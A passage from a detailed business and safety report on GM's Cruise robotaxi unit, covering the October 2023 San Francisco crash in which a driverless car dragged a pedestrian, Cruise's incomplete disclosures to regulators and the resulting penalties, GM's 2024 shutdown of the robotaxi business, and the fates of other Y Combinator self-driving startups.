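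It is less likely that SoftBank would have made Cruise more careful on the road, because its rights concerned money and share terms and it could name only one director. Keeping SoftBank also wouldn't have fully protected GM from a failure, since SoftBank's preferred shares ranked ahead of most of GM's in a sale or closure. The stronger objection is that GM paid $2.1 billion for shares it didn't need in order to control the company. A former employee told Mathews that GM offered Cruise's staff $11 to $12 a share in early 2024, after the San Francisco crash. At that price, SoftBank's original 90 million shares would have been worth about $1 billion.

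## The San Francisco service and the October 2023 crash

Cruise opened its driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022, a month before GM bought out SoftBank. The rides were free until June 2022, when the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for them during limited hours in parts of the city. Mathews puts the first fares in February, but Cruise's filing with the commission (2024) gives June. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo carry paying passengers throughout the city at any hour, but Cruise lost its driverless permits 75 days later.

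### Revenue goals and readiness

Cruise had 70 robotaxis on the road in San Francisco at the end of 2022 and had publicly promised $1 billion of revenue in 2025. One person who worked there told Mathews that the internal goal for the end of 2023 was $150 million a year. If the average fare were $20, $1 billion a year would require 50 million rides, or about 960,000 a week. Waymo was providing around half that many a week in mid-2026.

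Cruise's losses made waiting expensive. Hetzner (2023), in *GM boss Mary Barra's high-tech bet unraveling after Kyle Vogt departs*, reported that Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, up from $1.36 billion in the same months of 2022. The 2023 loss averaged about $7 million a day.

Cruise's employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. "These vehicles were not ready. And we would say as much," one told Mathews, pointing to the number of "unwanted public interactions" in the company's incident database. Cars froze in the middle of four-way stops or stopped when an emergency vehicle passed. They also had trouble detecting objects close to the ground, and staff joked that a Cruise car might run over the mayor's cat. Another former employee thought the company was getting close but had launched "a little bit too early".

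A third described the cars as "thoroughly tested" before the 2022 launch. Cruise had run billions of miles of simulation, then tests on private roads, then tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. In the early months, it shrank or stopped the fleet over even small problems. These accounts can both be right, because running a handful of closely watched cars differs from running a fleet of hundreds. Several people said the mood changed in 2023, when Vogt focused on growth. One claimed he was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment.

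The city's complaints were mostly about obstruction. In January 2023 San Francisco asked the commission to refuse Cruise's application for longer hours because the company's cars had stopped in traffic lanes, held up public transport and driven into scenes where firefighters were working. Residents found that a traffic cone on the hood would disable a robotaxi. Some slashed tyres or threw rocks, and one man repeatedly chased the cars with a hatchet. A podcast had to correct some of what the head of the city's transport agency had said on it about the companies' data.

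A week after the August vote, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise did. On the morning after the October crash, Cruise was still negotiating to expand again, and the DMV's director was due at its offices to discuss the San Francisco fleet.

### The crash at Fifth and Market

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi named Panini, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. When the light changed, both cars started towards an empty crosswalk on the far side of the junction. Just over a second later, a woman stepped into the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal.

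Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering consultancy Exponent, which reconstructed the next seconds from the robotaxi's recordings. Times in the table start from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| –7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| –5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane for the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| –4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
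| –2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| –0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| –0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | up to 7.7 mph |
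| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Firefighters freed the woman with heavy rescue tools, and an ambulance took her to hospital in critical condition, but she survived. Cruise called it the first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. That distance is too short to show how often the worst crashes would happen.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

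Exponent found no broken sensor, failed computer or software fault. The trouble lay in how the software interpreted what the sensors had recorded.

The driving system had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute. It checked whether she or the Nissan might enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they might hit each other, even though their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. After the Nissan struck her, the system identified her only intermittently. It finally braked because something was in the road ahead.

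The system then used tracking data from just before contact to work out where the impact had occurred. By then the woman was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. It treated this as less severe than a frontal collision with a person, so it ordered the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop and staying in place.

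The car was already in the outermost lane and should not have needed to move, but Cruise's stored map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software didn't accept the position as a proper stopping place. The robotaxi stopped after 20 feet only because the woman's body made one rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the system treated as a mechanical problem. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

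The car dragged the pedestrian because its system got her position wrong. Its failure to recognise her as a pedestrian was not the cause, because Cruise had programmed the collision software to treat any object that wasn't a vehicle as a person.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the same evidence and was much more critical of the design. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds when the woman was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California's traffic law requires drivers to take due care and slow down for someone in a crosswalk, or otherwise act to protect them.

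Cruise and Koopman also disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. When Cruise released the findings, it wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent wrote more cautiously in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact could have prevented contact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point, so a system that braked in response to a person being run over in the next lane would have had time to stop.

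A human driver probably wouldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent allows 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake, for a total of at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 were available. Exponent and Koopman agree, however, that an attentive human would have realised that the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without looking.

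Koopman also criticises Cruise for a design that let the car move by itself a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote assistance staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that months of criticism about stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly. This is his inference, because the passages on the reasons for the pullover rules are blacked out in Exponent's published review. By 2 November, one month after the crash, Cruise had written a software update that would have kept the car still, so the pullover probably reflected Cruise's priorities more than the limits of its technology. Koopman also thinks that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early and for business reasons.

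### What Cruise knew by morning

Two contractors working for Cruise came across signs of the dragging that night, but their information didn't reach the executives. One, a remote assistance operator, later recalled being able to "see and hear the bumps". The other, who was at the scene, found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the robotaxi and took more than 100 photographs and videos. Cruise's incident team first rated the crash as minor and didn't raise it to the highest level until 11:31 p.m., two hours later.

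At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in the company's online "war room" that the car had moved with the woman under it. The complete 45-second video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't alert anyone until 6:28 a.m. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met any regulator.

Cruise's leaders had spent the night dealing with headlines that blamed the company. The fire department's statement mentioned a woman pinned under an autonomous vehicle but not the Nissan. One executive wrote that Cruise was "under siege". Vogt wanted to release a four-second clip of the Nissan hitting the woman, and insisted on approving whatever went to the press.

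Senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to correct their public statement. Well into the afternoon, Cruise's press staff were still telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, though some of them knew this was false. Engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, refused, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". By about six that evening they had closed the war room.

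### What regulators saw and heard

Cruise briefed five sets of officials on 3 October. It planned to play the full video and answer questions, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself". Wood played the video from his home computer, whose internet connection kept failing.

| Officials | What they saw that day | Did anyone discuss the dragging? | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
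| Mayor's office | Full video, with connection problems | No | – |
| NHTSA | Video that froze and stopped before the dragging | No | Same afternoon |
| California DMV | Disputed | No | 13 October |
| Public Utilities Commission | Nothing, in a phone call | No | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, several times, with no problems | Yes, after officials asked | – |

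Cruise knew it was leaving the car's second movement out of its account to NHTSA. According to notes from the meeting to prepare for NHTSA, deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick called the movement the "biggest issue candidly". Fenrick expected to have to explain it, but NHTSA's staff didn't see that part of the video and so didn't ask, and nobody from Cruise raised it.

The DMV and Cruise still give different accounts of their meeting. According to the DMV, the video ended when the car first stopped, and its staff learned about the dragging later from another agency. All but one of the Cruise employees who attended said the DMV was shown the full video, though some couldn't remember how much of it was visible. The other employee remembered it as the DMV did. An examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Cruise says that DMV officials complained on 13 October that a new video wasn't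 the one they had seen, and asked for the nine-camera view. The full video had nine camera views, so the remark gives Cruise's version some support, but it doesn't show that the officials had seen the end.

Both sides may be describing the same faulty connection. Even so, Cruise could have told the DMV directly and didn't. One employee recalled hearing that a colleague at the meeting had felt they "dodged a bullet". The Public Utilities Commission has a similar dispute with Cruise. Cruise's representative said he offered to play the video during the phone call, and the commission's analyst swore that he did not.

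NHTSA also requires written reports describing what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise had made a paralegal mainly responsible for them. His first report, which Fenrick and the communications director had to approve, left out the dragging. He filed the ten-day report without a lawyer's review, stating that there was nothing new. Only the third report, in early November, mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward, a sentence Cruise added after GM pressed for it.

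### The inquiry and its limits

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. The department said it acted because the cars might not respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians and because Cruise's silence about the dragging had hindered its oversight. The next day Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators.

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". Nobody had been in charge of the response. Different employees went to different meetings, and some first learned of the dragging while watching the video with the officials they were briefing.

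Quinn Emanuel also concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise could hardly have hoped to hide from the DMV what it sent to NHTSA and showed to the city on the same day. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, interviewed no regulators, and left the assessment of the cars' safety to others.

The criminal case that followed makes this conclusion harder to accept in full. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to giving NHTSA a false record. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes the charge as including "the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation". The admission covers only the written report, and prosecutors accepted that Cruise had tried to show NHTSA the whole video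 and had sent a copy that day. A company also has good reason to accept a charge it might have beaten if doing so avoids a trial. Still, Cruise took responsibility for an offence that includes intent, ten months after its own inquiry had found no proof of intent.

### Suspensions, departures and penalties

After the suspension, Cruise could still test in California with safety drivers, but within days it stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars, which meant updating their software before they could run driverless again. Vogt resigned on 19 November and Daniel Kan a day later. In December Cruise dismissed nine more leaders and cut 24% of its staff, about 900 people. In all, 11 employees connected with the briefings left.

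| Who brought the case or claim | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The injured woman | Private settlement | $8 million to $12 million |
| Public Utilities Commission | Settlement proposed by May 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Consent order, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | Deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 | $500,000 |

Cruise had first offered the commission $75,000, although Fortune (2024) reported that the fine could reach $1.5 million. The three-year deferred prosecution agreement requires Cruise to run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. Prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, also opened an investigation.

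The three government penalties totaled about $2.1 million, less than Cruise had been losing every eight hours. The suspension did far more financial harm, because it closed the market on which Cruise had based its service and stopped the growth that was supposed to justify the losses. GM's shares fell below $30 for the first time in three years.

### What GM's ownership had to do with it

GM had the power to step in at any time because it controlled Cruise's board. Mary Barra chaired the board, and by May 2024 four of its seven directors were GM executives. Cruise sent GM regular mileage reports and told it about every major incident. GM's head of product safety, Regina Carto, and one of its senior lawyers held scheduled meetings with Cruise's leaders. But GM left daily operations to Cruise, including its dealings with regulators, its legal work and its communications. Quinn Emanuel found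 that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM".

GM's distance from Cruise was visible on the day of the suspension. Cruise's government affairs staff had heard the evening before that the DMV might act, but Barra still described Cruise's plans to expand on that morning's earnings call. Either the warning hadn't reached her or she didn't think it serious enough to change what she told investors.

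One explanation for the failure is that Cruise's independence had cut it off from a carmaker's safety habits. Car companies deal with NHTSA constantly and are used to reporting defects. The best evidence for this view is that GM's intervention got the dragging into the third crash report while one of Cruise's lawyers was still arguing that the report didn't need it. A financial analyst called Cruise's conduct "un-GM-like", and Barra agreed.

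The other explanation is that particular people failed. Vogt kept the fleet running and controlled what the press saw, and senior lawyers let a paralegal file incomplete reports. Steve Kenner, whom Cruise hired as chief safety officer in 2024, said the leaders had "exercised very poor judgment". This explanation was convenient for GM, which had put Vogt back in charge in December 2021 and could now present the problem as solved by his departure. But these people's conduct on 3 October does not explain why the software made the car drag a woman down the street the night before.

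Cruise's independence from GM explains the poor disclosure better than it explains the crash. GM's regular contact with Cruise about safety hadn't prevented the pullover design, and there is no evidence that closer supervision would have. GM's influence didn't always favour caution either. One former employee described a constant feeling that "GM expects us to produce", with Waymo ahead and pressure to get cars on the road. Cruise's leaders decided what to tell regulators, but GM had chosen to let them do so without much supervision.

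GM changed that arrangement within weeks. It made its general counsel, Craig Glidden, co-president of Cruise alongside the engineer Mo Elshenawy, and added a GM director to Cruise's board. GM's communications chief began attending some board meetings. Mark Reuss, by then GM's president, interviewed Kenner for the safety job. Kenner gained the power to veto every step in returning the cars to the road, even with humans driving, and Carto joined him at all his meetings with NHTSA.

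## How General Motors closed the robotaxi business and absorbed the rest

Cruise spent much of 2024 trying to restart its taxi service. It was testing cars again in Houston and other cities, and until December it said it was committed to a relaunch, as Mathews reported in *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). In June Cruise postponed the Origin indefinitely, and GM planned to use the next-generation Chevrolet Bolt instead.

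GM was also looking for investors to share the cost. It had bought out SoftBank and ruled out a stock market listing in 2022, so it now had to find new backers for a company that had lost its main market. Paul Jacobson, GM's finance chief, said in December that GM had talked to potential investors over the past year, but none of the options served its business and shareholders. He didn't say whether the investors had refused or offered terms GM wouldn't accept.

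### The decision of 10 December 2024

On 10 December GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and combine Cruise's engineers with its own. Its executives explained the decision on an investor call that afternoon, and S&P Global quoted the call at length.

Jacobson argued that a robotaxi business would need "a significant amount of incremental time and capital" beyond the $10 billion GM had already invested. He was right to focus on future costs, because GM couldn't recover the $10 billion by carrying on. But he didn't estimate how much more time or money it would take, so outsiders couldn't check his conclusion.

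Mary Barra added that the market was increasingly competitive. By then, Cruise had carried no passengers in driverless cars for more than a year, while Waymo had kept its service running. GM did not mention the October 2023 crash in its written statement, but the suspension that followed the crash was a major reason Cruise had fallen behind.

GM also preferred to put the technology in cars it sells. Barra said people love to drive their own vehicles "but not in every situation". Dave Richardson, who ran GM's software engineering, wanted to extend Super Cruise step by step to level 3 and beyond, without "the complexity of building and operating a robotaxi business". This plan reversed the order GM and Lyft had expected in 2016, when they thought self-driving cars would reach the public first through ride-hailing.

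The new plan suits a carmaker's finances because driver assistance can earn money while still incomplete, and the customer pays for the car, the energy and the parking. But it will probably bring in much less revenue than a robotaxi service might. In January 2025, GM expected Super Cruise to bring in about $2 billion a year within five years, according to Fortune (2025). GM had once expected $50 billion a year from Cruise by the end of the decade.

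GM could have afforded to continue. Its adjusted operating profit for 2024 was $14.9 billion even after Cruise's losses, according to its annual report. It spent $7.1 billion that year buying its own shares, more than four times what Cruise lost, and in December 2023 it had paid $10 billion in advance for another share purchase. "Capital allocation priorities" therefore meant a choice between uses of money that GM had. It returned far more to shareholders than Cruise would have needed for another year or two at the same rate.

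### What Cruise cost

GM reported Cruise's results separately from those of its car business. The losses below are adjusted operating losses, which leave out unusual charges. The last column shows how long Cruise would have taken to lose $18 million, roughly what it had raised from investors before the sale.

| Year | Adjusted operating loss | Days to lose $18 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $613 million | 10.7 |
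| 2018 | $728 million | 9.0 |
| 2019 | $1,004 million | 6.5 |
| 2020 | $887 million | 7.4 |
| 2021 | $1,196 million | 5.5 |
| 2022 | $1,890 million | 3.5 |
| 2023 | $2,695 million | 2.4 |
| 2024 | $1,701 million | 3.9 |
| **Total** | **$10.7 billion** | |

The first two figures come from General Motors' results for 2018, the next three from its annual report for 2021, and the rest from the 2024 report.

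The unusual charges were $1.06 billion in 2022 (when GM changed the terms of Cruise's staff shares), $478 million in 2023 and $1.1 billion in 2024. Adding them brings GM's share of the losses to about $13.4 billion, after the company subtracts the portion that fell on Cruise's outside shareholders.

Jacobson's $10 billion is close to the total in the table, but it measures the money GM had put in. Outside investors paid for some of Cruise's losses, and some of GM's money, such as the $2.1 billion it paid SoftBank, never reached Cruise.

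By Jacobson's figure, GM invested more than 550 times what Cruise had raised before the sale. That earlier funding would have covered less than four days of Cruise's losses in any of its last three years as a robotaxi developer.

Cruise's revenue was about $100 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It did not rise noticeably after Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, so fares can have made up only a small part of it. Revenue rose to $257 million in 2024, the year GM closed the service. The total for the six years was $770 million. KQED, using GM's filings, gave a figure of under $500 million, perhaps because it counted fewer years.

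When GM decided to close the robotaxi business, it was spending about $2 billion a year on Cruise. It expected to cut that by more than half, which would still leave several hundred million dollars a year for the work it was keeping.

### Buying out the other shareholders

GM owned about 80% of Cruise after it bought out SoftBank, and about 90% by December 2024. It bought shares from Cruise's staff every quarter, spending about $1.1 billion over three years. When it announced the closure, it already had agreements with other shareholders that would raise its stake to more than 97%.

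Those shareholders received very little. General Motors bought preferred shares from the later funding rounds, and one investor's common shares, for what it called an "insignificant amount" in its annual report. For a company with $187 billion of revenue, that could still be many millions of dollars, but in 2024 GM paid the remaining preferred shareholders about $1.2 billion less than the value of their shares on its books. In 2022 it had paid SoftBank $909 million more than the book value of SoftBank's shares.

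Under accounting rules, this saving counted as a gain for GM's own shareholders, and it made up a little over $1 of the $6.37 in earnings per share that GM reported for 2024.

SoftBank had therefore sold at a very good time. The remaining investors had priority for payment if Cruise was sold or closed, but that was worth little once GM had stopped funding the business and no other buyer had come forward.

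GM acquired the last few per cent of Cruise through a merger, which it completed on 4 February 2025 after Cruise's board, which GM already controlled, approved the offer. Cruise became a wholly owned subsidiary and kept its legal obligations from the crash. Its agreement with federal prosecutors runs until November 2027, and its settlement with NHTSA requires two years of extra reporting, which the regulator can extend to three. GM did not sign either agreement.

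### Job cuts and write-offs

On the day of the announcement, Barra told analysts that GM hadn't yet decided how many Cruise employees it would take on. Eight weeks later, GM cut about 1,000 Cruise jobs, half of those that remained.

The cuts of December 2023 would have left Cruise with about 2,900 employees. If 1,000 was half the staff in February 2025, about 900 more had left during 2024 without a layoff on that scale. Another 101 people in the San Francisco Bay Area lost their jobs on 3 July 2025, according to TTNews' *Cruise Cuts 101 Employees as GM Winds Down Robotaxi Program*, which drew on notices employers must file with the state.

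GM booked three large charges for stopping and closing the service. They account for the unusual charges of 2023 and 2024 mentioned above, but the amounts here also include the outside shareholders' share.

| Decision | Charge | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: Cruise takes its cars off the road | $529 million | Includes $250 million of non-cash charges |
| June 2024: Cruise postpones the Origin | $631 million | Mainly the written-off value of Origin assets |
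| December 2024: GM ends robotaxi funding | $522 million | Mainly job cuts, office leases and some intangible assets |
| **Total** | **$1.68 billion** | |

About $676 million of this was cash. GM had paid $287 million of it by the end of 2024 and expected to pay the rest in 2025. The other $1 billion was mostly a loss in the value of assets Cruise had already bought.

At the end of 2024, GM still valued Cruise's goodwill and other intangible assets at $570 million, down from $715 million a year earlier. That is close to the $581 million GM paid for the company in 2016, although the $570 million also includes assets Cruise acquired after that. GM could justify keeping most of the value on its books only if it expected Cruise's engineers and software to be useful for its own cars.

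### What GM kept

When the merger closed, GM announced it would integrate Cruise's technology into Super Cruise and extend the system to city streets. It did not name specific software or give a date. GM also did not say in either of its announcements what would happen to Cruise's cars. In August 2025, a GM spokeswoman said a fleet of human-driven cars with lidar was collecting data on public roads.

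*Building the driver of the future* (Haq, 2026) gives the fullest account of what passed from Cruise to GM. Rashed Haq worked at Cruise for more than five years as head of AI and robotics and now runs GM's work on autonomous vehicles. He writes that GM gained engineers and data from the millions of miles that Cruise's cars drove without a human, and he calls Cruise's work part of the "foundation" for eyes-off driving. He also describes hundreds of newer cars that collect data with the sensors and computers GM intends to use in production, so the new system doesn't depend on Cruise's old hardware.

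The return of Haq and others to GM is well documented. The transfer of data is plausible, based on a specific statement from the executive in charge. Much less is known about the software, because GM has not identified any part of Super Cruise that came from Cruise, and "foundation" could mean anything from working code to lessons about what to avoid.

Cruise's data is small compared with GM's own. Barra put Cruise's total at more than 5 million driverless miles. By December 2024, Super Cruise customers were driving 10 million miles a month, enough to match Cruise's total in about two weeks. By March 2026, nearly 700,000 cars had driven more than 800 million miles with Super Cruise.

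Super Cruise miles are easier than Cruise's robotaxi miles because most are on highways, with a driver who can correct mistakes. GM plans to offer eyes-off driving on highways first, so Cruise's records may be most useful later, when the system reaches city streets.

Cruise's experience also doesn't cover one difficult part of eyes-off driving, which is returning control to a person who may have been reading or watching a film. St. John and Householder describe how GM studies this at its technical centre in Warren, Michigan. Hundreds of volunteers have sat in real cars inside a 360-degree simulator while GM measured their eye movements, sweating and signs of stress.

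### Rehiring for eyes-off driving

GM began trying to rehire former Cruise employees six months after the February layoffs. It had recruited Sterling Anderson in May 2025 to run all product development. Anderson led Tesla's Autopilot programme about a decade ago and then worked at Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. On 6 August he told staff at a private meeting that GM would try to rehire some former Cruise employees and would recruit for its office in Mountain View, California, and elsewhere, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (*GM Plans Renewed Driverless-Car Push After Cruise Debacle*, Claims Journal, 2025).

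Haq returned soon afterwards. Ronalee Mann, another former Cruise executive, joined to simplify GM's systems and processes, according to iTiger's *General Motors Revamps Autonomous Drive Strategy, Rehires Former Cruise Executives*. Eighteen months after the closure, GM had rehired more than 100 people from Cruise, including senior managers who went back to their old roles, according to LeVine's *With Some 100 Rehired Cruise Employees, GM Pursues Eyes-Off Autonomous Cars*. Some came back from Nvidia, Uber and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. A hundred people is a useful core for an engineering team, but less than 3% of Cruise's peak staff.

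When GM closed the taxi business, it said it would keep working towards autonomous cars for private owners, and under the August plan it was rebuilding part of Cruise's team for that work. Haq told The Information, a technology news site, that GM was not resuming Cruise's ride-hailing business, according to Self Driving Cars 360's *GM Stock Climbs As Former Cruise Team Reportedly Returns*. Some news outlets, including Fox Business in *GM restarts driverless car program*, misleadingly presented the hiring as a new start for driverless cars at GM.

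GM had no public date for that product in August 2025. On 22 October it announced that eyes-off driving on mapped highways would arrive in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to EVXL's *GM Announces Eyes-Off Driving For Cadillac Escalade IQ In 2028* (2025). In March 2026 GM began testing the system on public roads with people supervising it. GM also runs the software in simulation, where Haq says it can cover about 100 years of human driving every day.

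Haq has said that after 2028 more models would get eyes-off highway driving, then the system would move into cities, and eventually nobody would need to sit in the driver's seat. Owners could then send the car on errands by itself, a hope that GM repeated in October 2026, as Chilton reported in *Forget DoorDash, GM Wants Your Next Car To Run Errands For You* (2026). Such a car would have to drive itself as fully as a robotaxi does, so GM would have to solve the problem it had been paying Cruise to work on.

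Anderson acknowledged the overlap between GM's plan and robotaxis in June 2026, telling Business Insider, "Ultimately, the two converge." GM plans to start on highways and keep adding roads until its system can drive everywhere a robotaxi fleet can (Popa, 2026, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*).

Anderson's remark is consistent with Haq's denial that GM is going back to ride-hailing, because the remark concerns what the cars will be able to do, not whether GM would run a taxi service with them. GM might avoid some of the expense of such a service if owners hired out their own cars, as Tesla plans to let its customers do, according to CBT News. GM has not announced such a scheme.

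On 21 October 2026 GM extended its eyes-off driving plans to pickups and other large SUVs, its best-selling and most profitable vehicles, but gave no date, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *GM Targets ‘Eyes-Off’ Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). The Escalade IQ is expensive and sells in small numbers, so the expansion is what would matter financially. Carmakers average a profit margin of about 10% on vehicles, while software services can reach 30% to 40%, according to the consultancy PwC. The bank UBS expects GM's digital revenue to grow from $3.2 billion in 2026 to $9.6 billion in 2036, though that total covers more than automated driving.

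GM is also developing a central computer that will run the driving system in its future vehicles and receive updates remotely. It is designing the computer in-house because carmakers that leave their software to many suppliers have trouble changing it later.

According to the same report, some car executives think that passing control between the car and the driver in eyes-off systems raises hard questions about safety and liability, and that too few buyers will want the feature. The systems on sale so far, such as Mercedes-Benz's, mostly work at low speed in small areas. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid told St. John and Householder that a group of carmakers is aiming to launch highway-speed systems in 2028, so GM will have competition even if it succeeds.

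### Whether GM left too early

GM's exit left Tesla as the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis, as Mathews noted in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (2024). The obvious criticism is that GM paid for the most expensive years of development and left just as the business began to grow. A column in Deadline Detroit goes further and treats Haq's return as a rebuke to Barra. It notes that investors once valued Cruise at $30 billion and says many people considered its technology better than Waymo's.

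The comparison with Waymo is weak evidence against GM's decision. In December 2024 Waymo had a driverless service and Cruise did not, whatever people had thought of Cruise's software in 2021. Cruise's $30 billion valuation was almost four years old, and GM had just spent a year talking to investors without reaching a deal.

GM says it can bring automated driving to far more people through the cars it sells. Haq argues that a carmaker can spread the cost of sensors, computers and software over millions of vehicles and learn from all of them. This is a reasonable case for automating personal cars, but it doesn't explain why GM couldn't also run a robotaxi business. GM's explanation relies on Jacobson's point about the time and capital that business would still need.

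Waymo's February 2026 funding round supports both sides. Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, which suggests that GM gave up on a market investors now consider extremely valuable. But the round was also larger than GM's total investment in Cruise. GM would have had to find money on that scale, probably supplying most of it alone, while rebuilding a service that had lost its California permits and its leaders.

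GM's decision to leave the taxi business was defensible on the evidence it had in December 2024, but its treatment of the engineers is harder to defend. On the day GM announced the exit, Barra told investors that Cruise's "world-class engineering talent" would help GM develop autonomous cars for private owners. GM then dismissed half of Cruise's staff, and by August 2025 it was planning to recruit some former Cruise employees for that work.

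## What became of other Y Combinator self-driving companies

Cruise was by far the best known of the self-driving startups Y Combinator funded, but its absorption by an established vehicle maker may not be typical. Readers can look up what happened to the others in Y Combinator's public directory, which lists more than 5,000 companies it has funded.

### Which companies count

The tag for self-driving vehicles in Y Combinator's directory doesn't give a usable list of such companies. In June 2026 it covered four companies, including a maker of drones that wash windows and roofs, a startup that builds depots for robotaxis, and Cruise (Y Combinator, 2026). Embark, which tested self-driving trucks on American highways for years, has only the trucking tag.

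A better, narrower rule is to count only companies that make software or systems that drive road or farm vehicles. Nine companies meet it. Hypermile is a marginal case because its product controlled only a truck's speed, but Cruise also started with driver assistance.

The rule excludes some related companies. Zendar makes radar for self-driving cars but doesn't make the systems that drive them. Flux Auto automates vehicles inside warehouses and factories, Teleo converts construction machines, and Red Barn Robotics builds a weeding robot. Ford bought Chariot, a commuter shuttle company from the Winter 2015 batch, but Chariot didn't make a driving system.

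Most of the batches below come from the directory. The rest come from VCBacked's *YC Automotive Companies*, which republishes directory data. It advertises 26 companies but lists eight twice, so it covers only 18, most of which don't work on automated driving. A dash means no figure is available or the column doesn't apply.

| Company | Batch | Product | Money raised | Outcome | Buyer | Type of buyer | Price |
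|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Winter 2014 | Robotaxis | over $18 million before sale | Sold 2016 | GM | Vehicle maker | $581 million at closing |
| Auro Robotics | Summer 2015 | Campus shuttles | – | Sold | Not named | Unknown | – |
| Embark Trucks | Winter 2016 | Self-driving trucks | up to $614 million from its listing | Listed 2021, sold 2023 | Applied Intuition | Technology company | about $71 million |
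| Starsky Robotics | Summer 2016 | Trucks with remote drivers | about $21 million | Closed 2020 | – | – | – |
| May Mobility | Summer 2017 | Shuttles and robotaxis | about $310 million | Independent | – | – | – |
| Bear Flag Robotics | Winter 2018 | Self-driving tractors | at least $11.5 million | Sold 2021 | John Deere | Vehicle maker | $250 million |
| Mars Auto | Winter 2019 | Self-driving trucks | – | Independent | – | – | – |
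| Hypermile | Summer 2020 | Fuel-saving cruise control for trucks | $1.5 million | Sold | Not named | Unknown | – |
| Faction | Winter 2021 | Driverless electric vehicles | – | Unclear | – | – | – |

### What the count can support

Vehicle makers bought two of the nine companies and a technology company bought one. Two more were sold to buyers that the directory doesn't name. One closed and two are still independent. The ninth, Faction, could be in either group, because VCBacked lists it once as active and once as inactive.

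A sale was therefore the most common outcome, but vehicle makers bought at most four of the nine companies, counting both whose buyers were unnamed. The total rises to five if Applied Intuition counts as an established supplier to the car industry, though that is a loose description of a software company that makes no vehicles.

The pattern looks much stronger when measured in dollars. GM and Deere together paid $831 million of the $902 million in known purchase prices, or 92%. Large deals like these are the ones that get reported, so people who follow the industry through the news would naturally conclude that vehicle makers buy these startups.

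Nine companies are too few to estimate a general rate. Even if they were a random sample, which they aren't, two out of nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere between 3% and 60%. Cruise is the case that suggested the pattern, and without it the count is one in eight. A startup that closed quietly after a year may also have no tag that would bring it up in a search, while one that Deere bought for $250 million is easy to find. Missing companies are therefore more likely to have failed than to have been sold, and counting them would lower the vehicle makers' share.

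The directory is also out of date in places. It still lists Embark as "public" with 300 employees, three years after the company was sold, even though the description beside it mentions the sale. It lists Bear Flag in New York, although the company was in Silicon Valley.

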